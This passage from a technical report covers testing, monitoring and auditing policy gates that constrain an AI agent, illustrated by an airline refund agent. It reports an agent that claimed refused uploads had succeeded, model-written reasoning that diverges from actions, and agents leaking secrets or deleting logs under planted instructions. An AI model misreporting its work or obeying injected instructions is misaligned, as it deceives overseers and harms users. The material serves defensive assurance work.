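The same method shows whether a policy permits too much. The airline asks the solver to find an unapproved refund above $200 that the policy allows. Suppose one rule permits any refund for a cancelled flight, and somebody mistypes the limit as $2000 in the rule that prohibits unapproved refunds above $200. The solver could then return an unapproved $201 refund for a cancelled flight as a counterexample.

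AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that runs such queries. It finds permissions that a prohibition always overrides, permissions that duplicate a broader one, conditions that contradict themselves, and actions that the policy always refuses. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a developer splits a photo-sharing rule into three simpler ones, and the tool finds that the new version is less permissive because owners can no longer view their own private photos.

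*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five analyses of this kind are correct, assuming the solver is correct. If an analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it returns is real. The tool found likely mistakes in three of eight example applications, and the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar tool for CEL, Google's language for short conditions. That tool limits how deeply it examines nested data.

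The airline cannot use a solver to confirm that $200 is the right limit or that an approval record is genuine. Oracle likewise says that its design for checking agents' plans does not prove that the model or the whole system behaves correctly.

### Proving an invariant

Each query above concerns a single request. An invariant is a statement that stays true however many actions the agent takes, such as "no account receives more than $500 in a day". For N2, the proof is that the total starts at zero and the gate permits a refund only if the new total is at most $500. The total therefore stays at or below $500 however many refunds the gate permits.

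*Tether* applies this kind of reasoning to its policy of 24 rules. The user describes a bad state, and a language model tries to write either a proof that no permitted sequence reaches it or an example of one that does. Lean, a program that checks proofs, then checks the result, so a mistake by the model cannot pass as a proof. The researchers proved seven invariants. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, and the part about the context's label goes like this:

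1. At the start, the context's label is at most Sensitive, the level below Secret.
2. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the label.
3. The policy refuses both actions when the data is labelled Secret.
4. A permitted action therefore never raises the label above Sensitive.

The full proof also has to show that Secret data keeps its label when a program copies it to another file.

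The proof covers sequences of any length, but it takes the labels as given. If somebody labels a password file Internal, the agent can read it and the theorem still holds. The theorem also assumes that Tether correctly infers what each command did. The researchers tested that assumption separately by generating random chains of file operations, running them with randomly chosen commands, and comparing Tether's verdicts and labels with the correct ones.

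A policy that blocked everything would satisfy all seven invariants, so the researchers also tested their drafts on recorded runs. They checked the invariants again after each revision, because a change meant to reduce false blocks could have allowed a leak.

### Choosing test cases

Ordinary tests are still necessary, partly because they also exercise the code that collects the facts. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generate at least one compliant case and one violation for each regulation, plus cases just on either side of any numerical threshold. For N1, the airline should test unapproved refunds of $200 and $201, an approved refund of $300, a $300 refund whose approval belongs to another booking, and a $300 refund while the approval system is down.

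*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends mutation tests, in which someone deliberately introduces an error into a rule and reruns the tests. If the airline changes N1's limit from $200 to $250 and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. A test set whose only large refund is $300 would miss this change.

People who did not write the policy should write some of the tests. In one pipeline in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the same model translates the policy and judges whether the resulting verdicts are right, so if it misreads a clause both times, there is no disagreement to reveal the error. Automatically generated tests also leave gaps. Tuan and Sanyal's method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements in their study, compared with 33.1% for tests built around imagined users.

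The tests may contain mistakes too. *MANTRA* (2026) describes each task twice, once as a model of what the tools do and once as a set of compliance checks. A solver then looks for a series of tool calls on which the two descriptions disagree. Each disagreement exposes a mistake in one of the descriptions before anyone uses the test to score an agent.

### Judging real traffic without blocking it

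Real requests include cases that nobody thought to test. In a replay, the airline runs the new policy on stored requests. In log-only mode, the policy runs on live requests, but the gate does not enforce its decisions.

In AgentCore, each policy can be active or log-only. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore counts how often a log-only policy matches a request and how often it would have changed the decision. The second count matters more, because a prohibition may match many requests that the active policies already refuse. For the same reason, a count of zero changed decisions can mislead. If the airline tests a prohibition for a new voucher tool before any active rule permits that tool, the prohibition changes no decisions, even if it is badly written. The airline should also check the separate count of incomplete evaluations before relying on a zero.

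People have to review the changed decisions because some of the new blocks may be correct. Suppose the policy would have blocked 120 of 10,000 refund requests, and staff find that 30 of those 120 broke a norm and 90 did not. The false-block rate is about 0.9% of compliant requests, but three-quarters of the blocks would have been mistakes.

Staff also need to review some of the 9,880 requests that the policy would have allowed, because the blocked requests alone can't show how many violations it missed. If they find 5 violations in a random sample of 500, the policy probably missed about 99 in total and would have caught only 30 of roughly 129. Tuan and Sanyal describe a real case in which a bank tested an agent for screening new customers without letting it make decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two people on a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule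 dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

A replay can rule out a bad policy early. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

These methods cannot show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the gate never refuses anything. For rules with a running total, they can also miscount blocks. Suppose the agent pays refunds of $180, $190, $150 and $100 to one account in a day. An active N2 would refuse the $150 refund and then allow the $100 one, for a total of $470. In log-only mode, the $150 refund goes through, so the total reaches $520 and then $620, and the log shows two blocks instead of one.

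Agents react to refusals in very different ways. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in restricted environments. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 such refusals, while runs refused for lack of privileges averaged only 1.4. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) describe an agent that had four uploads refused. Each time, it didn't try again and reported that the upload had succeeded. An airline agent that did this would tell passengers their refunds were on the way when the refunds had been refused.

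### Trials with the gate switched on

The airline therefore has to run the agent with the gate set to block, first on simulated passengers and then on a small share of real ones. It should measure violations, successful attacks, completed tasks, time and cost on the same version, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another.

Singh and Srinivasa's main experiment shows why. A coding agent had to upload reports to an approved service, and some of the files it read contained an attacker's instructions. The researchers counted an attack as harmful if a planted secret reached a server, if the agent contacted an unapproved server, or if a protected file changed. These are four of their five configurations:

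| Protection | Harmful attack runs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, with a gate that forwards requests to the approved service | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| As above, with a search for lines from the secret file | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox looks perfect only if one ignores the legitimate uploads it blocked. The gate allowed these uploads again but checked only their destination, so the agent could send a secret to the approved service. The search for complete lines still missed an attack that sent the secret value without its label.

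Average task success can also hide inconsistency. In the customer-service trials of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63% of its airline attempts without the Forge monitor but solved only 34% of the tasks on all four attempts. With Forge, the share of tasks solved on all four attempts rose to 62% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 76% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

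Measurements of time and cost should include whatever the agent does after a refusal. In Forge's test with the drug-label database, requesting approval and trying again raised the cost per run by about a fifth.

### How the scoring can go wrong

A benchmark may count an attack as successful even though the gate stopped it. One AgentDojo attack tells the agent to invite a stranger to a Slack workspace, add him to a channel and later remove him. The benchmark scores this attack by the calls the agent attempts, whether or not they take effect. With Forge's provenance policy and the benchmark's own simple defence, the benchmark recorded 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs. Forge had blocked all the attacker's calls in 33 of those runs, and the other 10 attacks worked through the agent's unchecked final reply. This is why the success rate given earlier was 0.9% by attempts but 0.2% by effects.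 The rate by attempts shows how often the agent obeyed the attacker, but only the rate by effects measures how well the gate works.

The opposite mistake is to miss harm that did occur. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the scoring program searched for the secret in several forms but missed three leaks in which the agent had encoded it differently. The researchers found these leaks because they had kept the data that reached the server. The gate's log would not have been enough, because it records decisions and not the data delivered.

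A count of zero harmful runs is weak evidence that a gate works if the attack also fails without it. In several of Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the unprotected agent never attempted the forbidden change, so those tests can't show whether the gate prevents it. Crashed runs also make the count uncertain. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) doesn't credit a defence with prevention when an attempt is inconclusive. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's configurations, 4 of 8 valid attack runs were harmful and an error in the judge model spoiled another 4, so the true count for all 12 runs could be anywhere from 4 to 8.

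Testers also have to decide in advance which events count. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that two reasonable logs of the same run can lead to different verdicts. For example, N5 requires a message within 24 hours of a refund. The same message may be late if the log dates the refund from the agent's request, but on time if the log dates it from the bank's transfer.

### What a few clean trials prove

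In one of Forge's experiments, an agent leaked secret files in all five trials without the monitor and in none of five with it. This is good evidence that the monitor helped, but weak evidence about how often it might fail.

If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

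| Trials without a violation | Violation rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A 1% bound may still be too weak, because an airline that pays 1,000 refunds a day could have ten violations a day and still meet it. Establishing very low rates takes many trials, so the airline should use a solver or a proof for exact norms such as N1 and N2, and use trials for N4 and for the agent's behaviour.

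The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten repeats of one task are not ten independent trials. Both remaining failures in the sandbox results table came from the same task, and another 30 repeats of the other tasks might not have revealed them. Attackers also look for whatever the testers left out, so a rate measured on known attacks may not hold for new ones.

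### When something changes

The airline should number each version of the policy and store it with its tool definitions and test results. Before a new version takes effect, the solver can compare it with the old one and list what it newly permits. The new rules can then run in log-only mode. If an active rule causes trouble, AgentCore lets the airline switch it back to log-only, but that also removes the rule's protection. For a rule such as N1, it is safer to return to the previous version. Changing rules about earlier actions ends all open sessions, and AWS warns that the next request in each of them fails with an error, so the airline should make these changes when few sessions are open.

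A policy can also stop working even if nobody has edited it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The tests rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the documents the system relies on change. New tool definitions should trigger them too. The airline should also run the tests on a schedule, because some changes come without notice. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a scenario in which a provider silently updates a model, and the share of support tickets that an agent routes correctly drops from 93% to 71%.

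The policy engine should return the same verdict on the same facts every time, so a single changed verdict deserves investigation. An agent's results vary from run to run, so small changes are hard to detect. The airline would need more than 500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 88% at the usual 5% significance level.

Rules can become outdated when the tools they govern change. If a developer renames the refund tool's `amount` argument, a rule that uses the old name may never apply again. The check in *NOMOS* that compares rules with tool definitions takes milliseconds, so the airline can repeat it every time it loads the rules. The check would not detect a change in what an argument means. Suppose the payment tool counts in cents, so N1's limit is 20000, and an update switches the tool to dollars. The names still match, but the agent may now pay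 $20,000 without approval. A test that attempts a $201 refund against a copy of the payment system would reveal the error.

### Is the policy ready?

Whoever approves the policy should ask for evidence of the following:

- Every clause of the written policy has a rule, or a recorded reason for not having one.
- The solver finds no rule that can never take effect and no permitted request that breaks an exact norm.
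- For each limit that depends on earlier actions, somebody has proved the invariant or can list the sequences they tested.
- The tests include both sides of every threshold and missing facts, and at least one test fails when somebody damages a rule.
- Log-only running lasted long enough to include unusual days, such as a storm that cancelled hundreds of flights, and staff reviewed allowed requests as well as would-be blocks.
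- The live trials used the model and tools that will go into service, and they report violations, attacks, completed tasks, time and cost together.
- The attacks worked without the gate, and the scores reflect what happened to money and data.
- The number of independent trials supports the violation rate that the airline is willing to accept.
- A named person can restore the previous version within minutes and knows which changes require new tests.

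## Recording decisions so that behaviour can be explained and audited

When a refund goes wrong, the airline has to explain why the agent proposed it and why the gate allowed or blocked it. The gate applies a fixed policy to a few facts, so the airline can explain the gate's decision exactly if it has kept the right records. Explaining the agent's proposal is harder, especially when a language model made it.

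### A record for the $240 refund

In the earlier example, the gate refused a $240 refund under N1, a supervisor approved it, and the gate then let the payment through. The airline should store a decision record for each verdict:

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | 14:10 |
| Who asked | Customer-service agent, for the passenger on booking K7Q2 | The same |
| Action | Pay a refund of $240 on K7Q2 | The same |
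| Approval found | None | $240 on K7Q2, given at 14:09 |
| Approver | None | The supervisor's staff number |
| Policy version | 31, with its hash | 31, with its hash |
| Rule applied | None, so default deny | The refund permission |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |
| Payment reference | None | From the payment system |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

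The record must also include the source of each fact, since some facts come from the airline's own systems and others from the model. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes a similar separation between facts from a system of record and summaries, predictions or inferences. If the recorded source of an approval was the model's own text, an auditor would know that N1 had offered no protection.

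The first attempt was denied by default, so there is no rule to cite. The record should instead list the permission that came closest to applying and the condition that failed. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell a refund that needed approval from one that failed because of a misspelled field name.

### Replaying the decision

An auditor can check the second verdict in four steps:

1. Fetch version 31 of the policy and confirm that its hash matches the one in the record.
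2. Give the recorded facts to the same version of the policy engine.
3. Compare the new verdict and rule with the recorded ones.
4. Look up the approval and the payment in the systems they came from.

The first three steps show that the verdict follows from the policy and the recorded facts, and the fourth tests whether those facts were true. The auditor has to use the facts as they stood at 14:10. If the airline keeps only its current staff list, an email that complied with N3 in March may look like a violation in June because the recipient has since left.

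A replay can also show what change would have led the engine to allow a refused request. The auditor changes one fact about the request and runs the engine again. The engine allows the refund if the amount is $200, or if a supervisor has approved $240 for this booking. The request was therefore refused because the amount was above $200 and nobody had approved it.

N4 is harder to replay because a judge model may give the same email a different score the second time. The airline should store the score, the threshold, the model version and everything the judge read. A replay can then confirm that a score of 0.45 was below the threshold of 0.5, but a person has to decide whether 0.45 was reasonable. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) recommends recording the uncertainty as well. A risk of 0.4 calls for more caution if the plausible range is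 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45.

### AgenticRei's audit record

AgenticRei, the gate whose policy language an earlier section described, writes a structured record of every decision. According to Joshi and colleagues, the record contains the rule that matched, the time the check took, the issuers of any credentials that came with the request, and a hash of the policy in force. An auditor can use the hash to establish which rules applied at the time, but only if the organisation has kept a copy of every version of the policy, because nobody can reconstruct a policy from its hash.

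Joshi and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the record. First, it contains the names of attributes but not their values. For the $240 refund, an auditor could see that the request had an amount and that the supervisors' office had issued an approval, but not that the amount was $240. A full replay would require all the facts that the engine received. Second, the log is append-only but not tamper-evident, so an auditor has to trust whoever administers it. The paper describes the record as machine-verifiable evidence for auditors, which is too generous while these gaps remain.

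A third gap is that someone could change the verdicts without changing the policy's hash, by editing the program that extracts each request and labels payments as high-value. The airline should also record the versions of the extractor and the engine.

These records matter partly because of what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. They report that financial services organisations deploy an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax its confirmation requirements and raise its limits. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but the oversight of a cautious pilot project. The product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy, so when somebody challenges a decision, none of them can work out who authorised the action.

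A policy hash solves only part of this problem. Suppose the airline raises N1's limit from $200 to $250, then $400, then $1,000. An auditor can use the record of an unapproved $900 refund to find the policy version, but the airline also needs to record who approved each version and why.

For duties such as N5, Joshi and colleagues plan to store signed receipts alongside the obligations. The airline's email server could sign a statement that it had delivered the refund notice, and one query could list every notice due that month with its deadline and evidence of delivery. A delivery receipt would not prove that the message was accurate, so the airline should also keep the text.

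### Making changes to the log detectable

An append-only log lets programs add records but not edit or delete them. Permissions enforce this restriction, so an administrator who can change permissions can remove it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them.

The usual method is a hash chain. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be three records, and let H be the hash function:

h₁ = H(r₁)

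h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Each hash depends on all the records before it. If somebody changes the amount in r₂ from $240 to $24, the recomputed h₂ no longer matches the stored one. If they replace h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches.

Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from r₂ onwards. The airline should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. If it does so every hour, an insider can rewrite at most the last hour of records without leaving evidence. Somebody outside the insider's control has to keep a hash, but that party never has to see the records. Sirkkavaara's claim that hash chains provide tamper-evidence without a trusted third party is true only in that sense.

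A hash chain cannot reveal a record that nobody wrote. If the payment system paid 1,000 refunds and the log contains 998 permissions, two payments either bypassed the gate or lost their records. The airline should compare the payments with the log every day. The gate should also write its record before it releases a payment, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave a payment without a record. Haryanto's text requires this order, but the accompanying algorithm shows the action to the operator before writing the log entry.

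A hash chain also doesn't make a record true. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 advisory that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American and other allied agencies, describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Investigators have a better chance of noticing the attack if the record includes the origin of each request and not just the agent's name.

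### Why a BDI agent chose its plan

A program can save a BDI agent's beliefs, goals and plans each time the agent makes a choice. These data determine the choice, so an explanation built from them can be accurate.

The commuting agent of Winikoff and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how this works. Suppose the agent values sustainability, has no car and lives too far from work to walk. In the example, a train ticket costs 1, the expected fine for travelling without one is 1.5, and a ride-sharing service costs 3. This agent dislikes spending on the public good, so it doubles the ticket's cost to 2. Because it values sustainability, it treats the train as equal in speed to a car and compares only the costs. It takes the train without a ticket because the expected fine is the lowest of the three costs.

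The same numbers show what would have had to differ:

| Change | What the agent does instead |
|---|---|
| The multiplier is below 1.5 | Buys a ticket |
| The expected fine is above 2 | Buys a ticket |
| The norm does not apply to this passenger | Takes the train without needing a ticket |
| The agent does not value sustainability | Uses the ride-sharing service |

An explanation can then include the norm, the expected fine and the preference that determined the agent's choice. Winikoff and colleagues leave such explanations to future work, but give the example of an agent that walks to avoid being fined for travelling without a ticket.

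Some explanations also need the agent's history. In another of their scenarios, an agent prefers to go to the office because it has already used up its days for working from home. The trip fails, the agent is running late for a meeting, and it works from home. A record of its final choice alone would show only that it broke the norm, so the saved data must include failed plans.

For the $240 refund, a BDI agent's data might show that it had a goal of settling the passenger's request, believed that the fare was $240, and rejected immediate payment because of N1, so it asked a supervisor. With a fare of $190, it would have paid at once. If the booking system had supplied the wrong fare, the data would still show the true reason for the agent's choice, but investigators would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the error.

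An accurate explanation may also be useless to the person who asked for it. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness to the system's workings and usefulness to the reader as separate goals. A passenger needs to know which condition her request failed to meet and how to challenge the decision, so a multiplier of 2 is of no use to her.

### Why a language model proposed the refund

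A language model can also give a reason for its action. Before calling the refund tool, it might write that the passenger is entitled to $240 because the airline cancelled the flight. But the model produces this text the same way it produces the tool call, and nothing in the agent's loop forces the call to follow from the text. Raza and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not match the model's internal reasoning.

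Two of the 2026 experiments described earlier show that a model's words can diverge from its actions or their results. In *Think Before You Act*, the model's text did not match its failure to refer an order, and Singh and Srinivasa's agent reported refused uploads as successful. Auditors can detect both mismatches by comparing the text with the record of actions. They cannot use this comparison to detect a plausible but false reason for an action, because the text and the action agree.

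Raza and colleagues propose a "minimal explanation packet" for each outcome. It contains a summary of the plan with the rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, the tool calls and their results, any policy rules that applied, and signatures with timestamps. Before the system releases a decision, a check confirms the signatures and hashes and measures how closely the actions match the plan. If the check fails, the system alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

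This check would catch an agent that planned to ask a supervisor but paid the refund instead, though it would not catch a false reason. A rollback cannot recover money that has already left the airline, so for payments the check would have to run before the tool call. The packet is still a proposal, and the survey does not test it on a deployed system.

A better way to test a stated reason is to change it and run the model again. Suppose the airline has stored the full prompt for the refund and runs three versions of it 20 times each against a copy of the payment system. In this invented example, the model's written reasoning cites the cancelled flight:

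| Prompt | Runs in which the model proposes the refund |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Without the cancellation | 17 of 20 |
| Without the passenger's threat to complain | 3 of 20 |

The threat appears to have influenced the model far more than the cancellation did. But the result only shows how the model tends to behave with this prompt, and cannot establish what caused its behaviour in a particular run. Removing a sentence may also change the prompt in ways the tester did not intend.

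The test requires the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. Haryanto argues that an agent's planner should keep no memory between calls, so that auditors can reproduce each proposal from its inputs. That would make the inputs easier to collect, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical. The airline should store the prompt, the tool results, the model version and settings, and the response, and expect reruns to produce a range of answers.

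The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for auditable "reasoning logs" to support human review. These logs are worth keeping because they can show that a model misread a rule or followed an instruction in a hotel's document. But the airline should label them as the model's account of its reasoning, and should not tell a passenger that a reason determined the outcome unless the policy engine's record confirms it.

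### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An airline's ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens its job applicants probably is.

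Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

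Article 12 does not mention hash chains, policy versions or replay. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for such records, argues that oversight of agents can be effective only if the system records a decision and a reason for every consequential action. This is a sensible design, but it goes beyond the text of Article 12. Sirkkavaara also asks whether the bodies that assess high-risk systems want records per action, per session or per day, and the forum replies do not settle the question.

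Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Springlex, 2024).

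None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The current dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system in use before the date that applies to it generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. An airline that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for some time, though replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

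The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly and to keep relevant data. The Office can fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information, so a company that passed off a model's written reasoning as the established cause of a decision would risk a fine.

### What the security agencies recommend

The advisory has no legal force, but it is more specific about agents than the AI Act. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The other contributors were the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

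The agencies want a central policy engine to check each request while the agent runs, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a customer-support agent's scheduling tool, and the agent continues to rely on earlier authorisations. The attacker then reaches account functions, followed by the agents that handle billing and refunds.

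The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend giving agents no write access to logs. In another scenario, an employee asks an agent to install security patches and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. Under the agencies' advice, a person would review any request to delete logs before the agent could act on it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should also decide which actions need human approval. A written N1 meets that condition, but an instruction to ask a supervisor "when appropriate" leaves the decision to the agent.

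The advisory recommends that organisations monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions, and compare an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour. It also notes that the resulting logs are long and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. Suppose the airline's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, and each call produces a 2-kilobyte decision record and 50 kilobytes of surrounding conversation. Six months of decision records would take about 36 gigabytes, and the conversations about 900. Storing either is affordable, but nobody can read that much text. The airline should search the decision records first, and each record should link to the relevant conversation.

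The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. The airline's agent pays refunds and reads medical information, so it does not meet that condition. An airline that deploys it anyway has more reason to follow the rest of their advice.

### Private data in the records

A detailed log can contain the information that N3 and N4 protect. If the gate blocks an email that mentions a passenger's surgery, the log may hold the email's full text, and engineers who have no access to bookings can read it there. AgenticRei stores only attribute names, which reduces this risk but prevents replay.

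The airline could instead keep the sensitive values in a separate encrypted store, with few readers and a fixed deletion date, and put only their hashes in the main log. A plain hash offers little protection for a value that is easy to guess. If refunds are whole-dollar amounts up to $500, anyone can hash all 500 possibilities and see which one matches. The airline should add a long random number, called a salt, to each value before hashing it, and keep the salt with the value. Deleting the value and its salt later leaves the hash chain intact, so auditors can still confirm that nobody altered the log, but they can no longer replay the decision.

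Raza and colleagues note that EU data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so the airline has to choose a period long enough for complaints and audits but no longer than it can justify. They also recommend giving each reader a different view of the same record. The passenger would get a plain explanation and a way to appeal, while the auditor would get the signed evidence.

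An auditor may need to check one passenger's record without seeing anyone else's. The airline can hash each record, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to a log of a million, the airline needs to disclose only that record and about 20 hashes.

### Good records of a bad rule

Suppose somebody mistypes N1's limit as $2,000. The agent pays an unapproved refund of $1,500, and the gate writes a complete record. The policy's hash matches, the replay returns "allow", and the log shows no sign of tampering. These checks confirm that the gate applied the rule as written, but they don't reveal that the limit was wrong.

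Sirkkavaara makes a related distinction between evidence and a verdict. A log supplies the evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether the system complies with the law. In a reply, Wehrung objects that a focus on individual actions can distract from the earlier question of why the agent was given its permissions. If an agent can read, export and delete data, the organisation should explain why it granted all three permissions together. Sirkkavaara agrees, but answers that nobody outside the organisation can test the explanation without records of what the agent did.

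Wehrung also warns organisations against using audit tools they cannot inspect. The airline should be able to rerun a sample of decisions on a copy of the policy engine that its supplier does not control.

Auditors should look at patterns across records as well as at single decisions. If refunds between $1,000 and $2,000 never have an approver, somebody should check the limit. If one supervisor approved 50 refunds in two minutes, every record will contain a valid approval, but the timestamps will show that the supervisor approved them too quickly to have read the requests.
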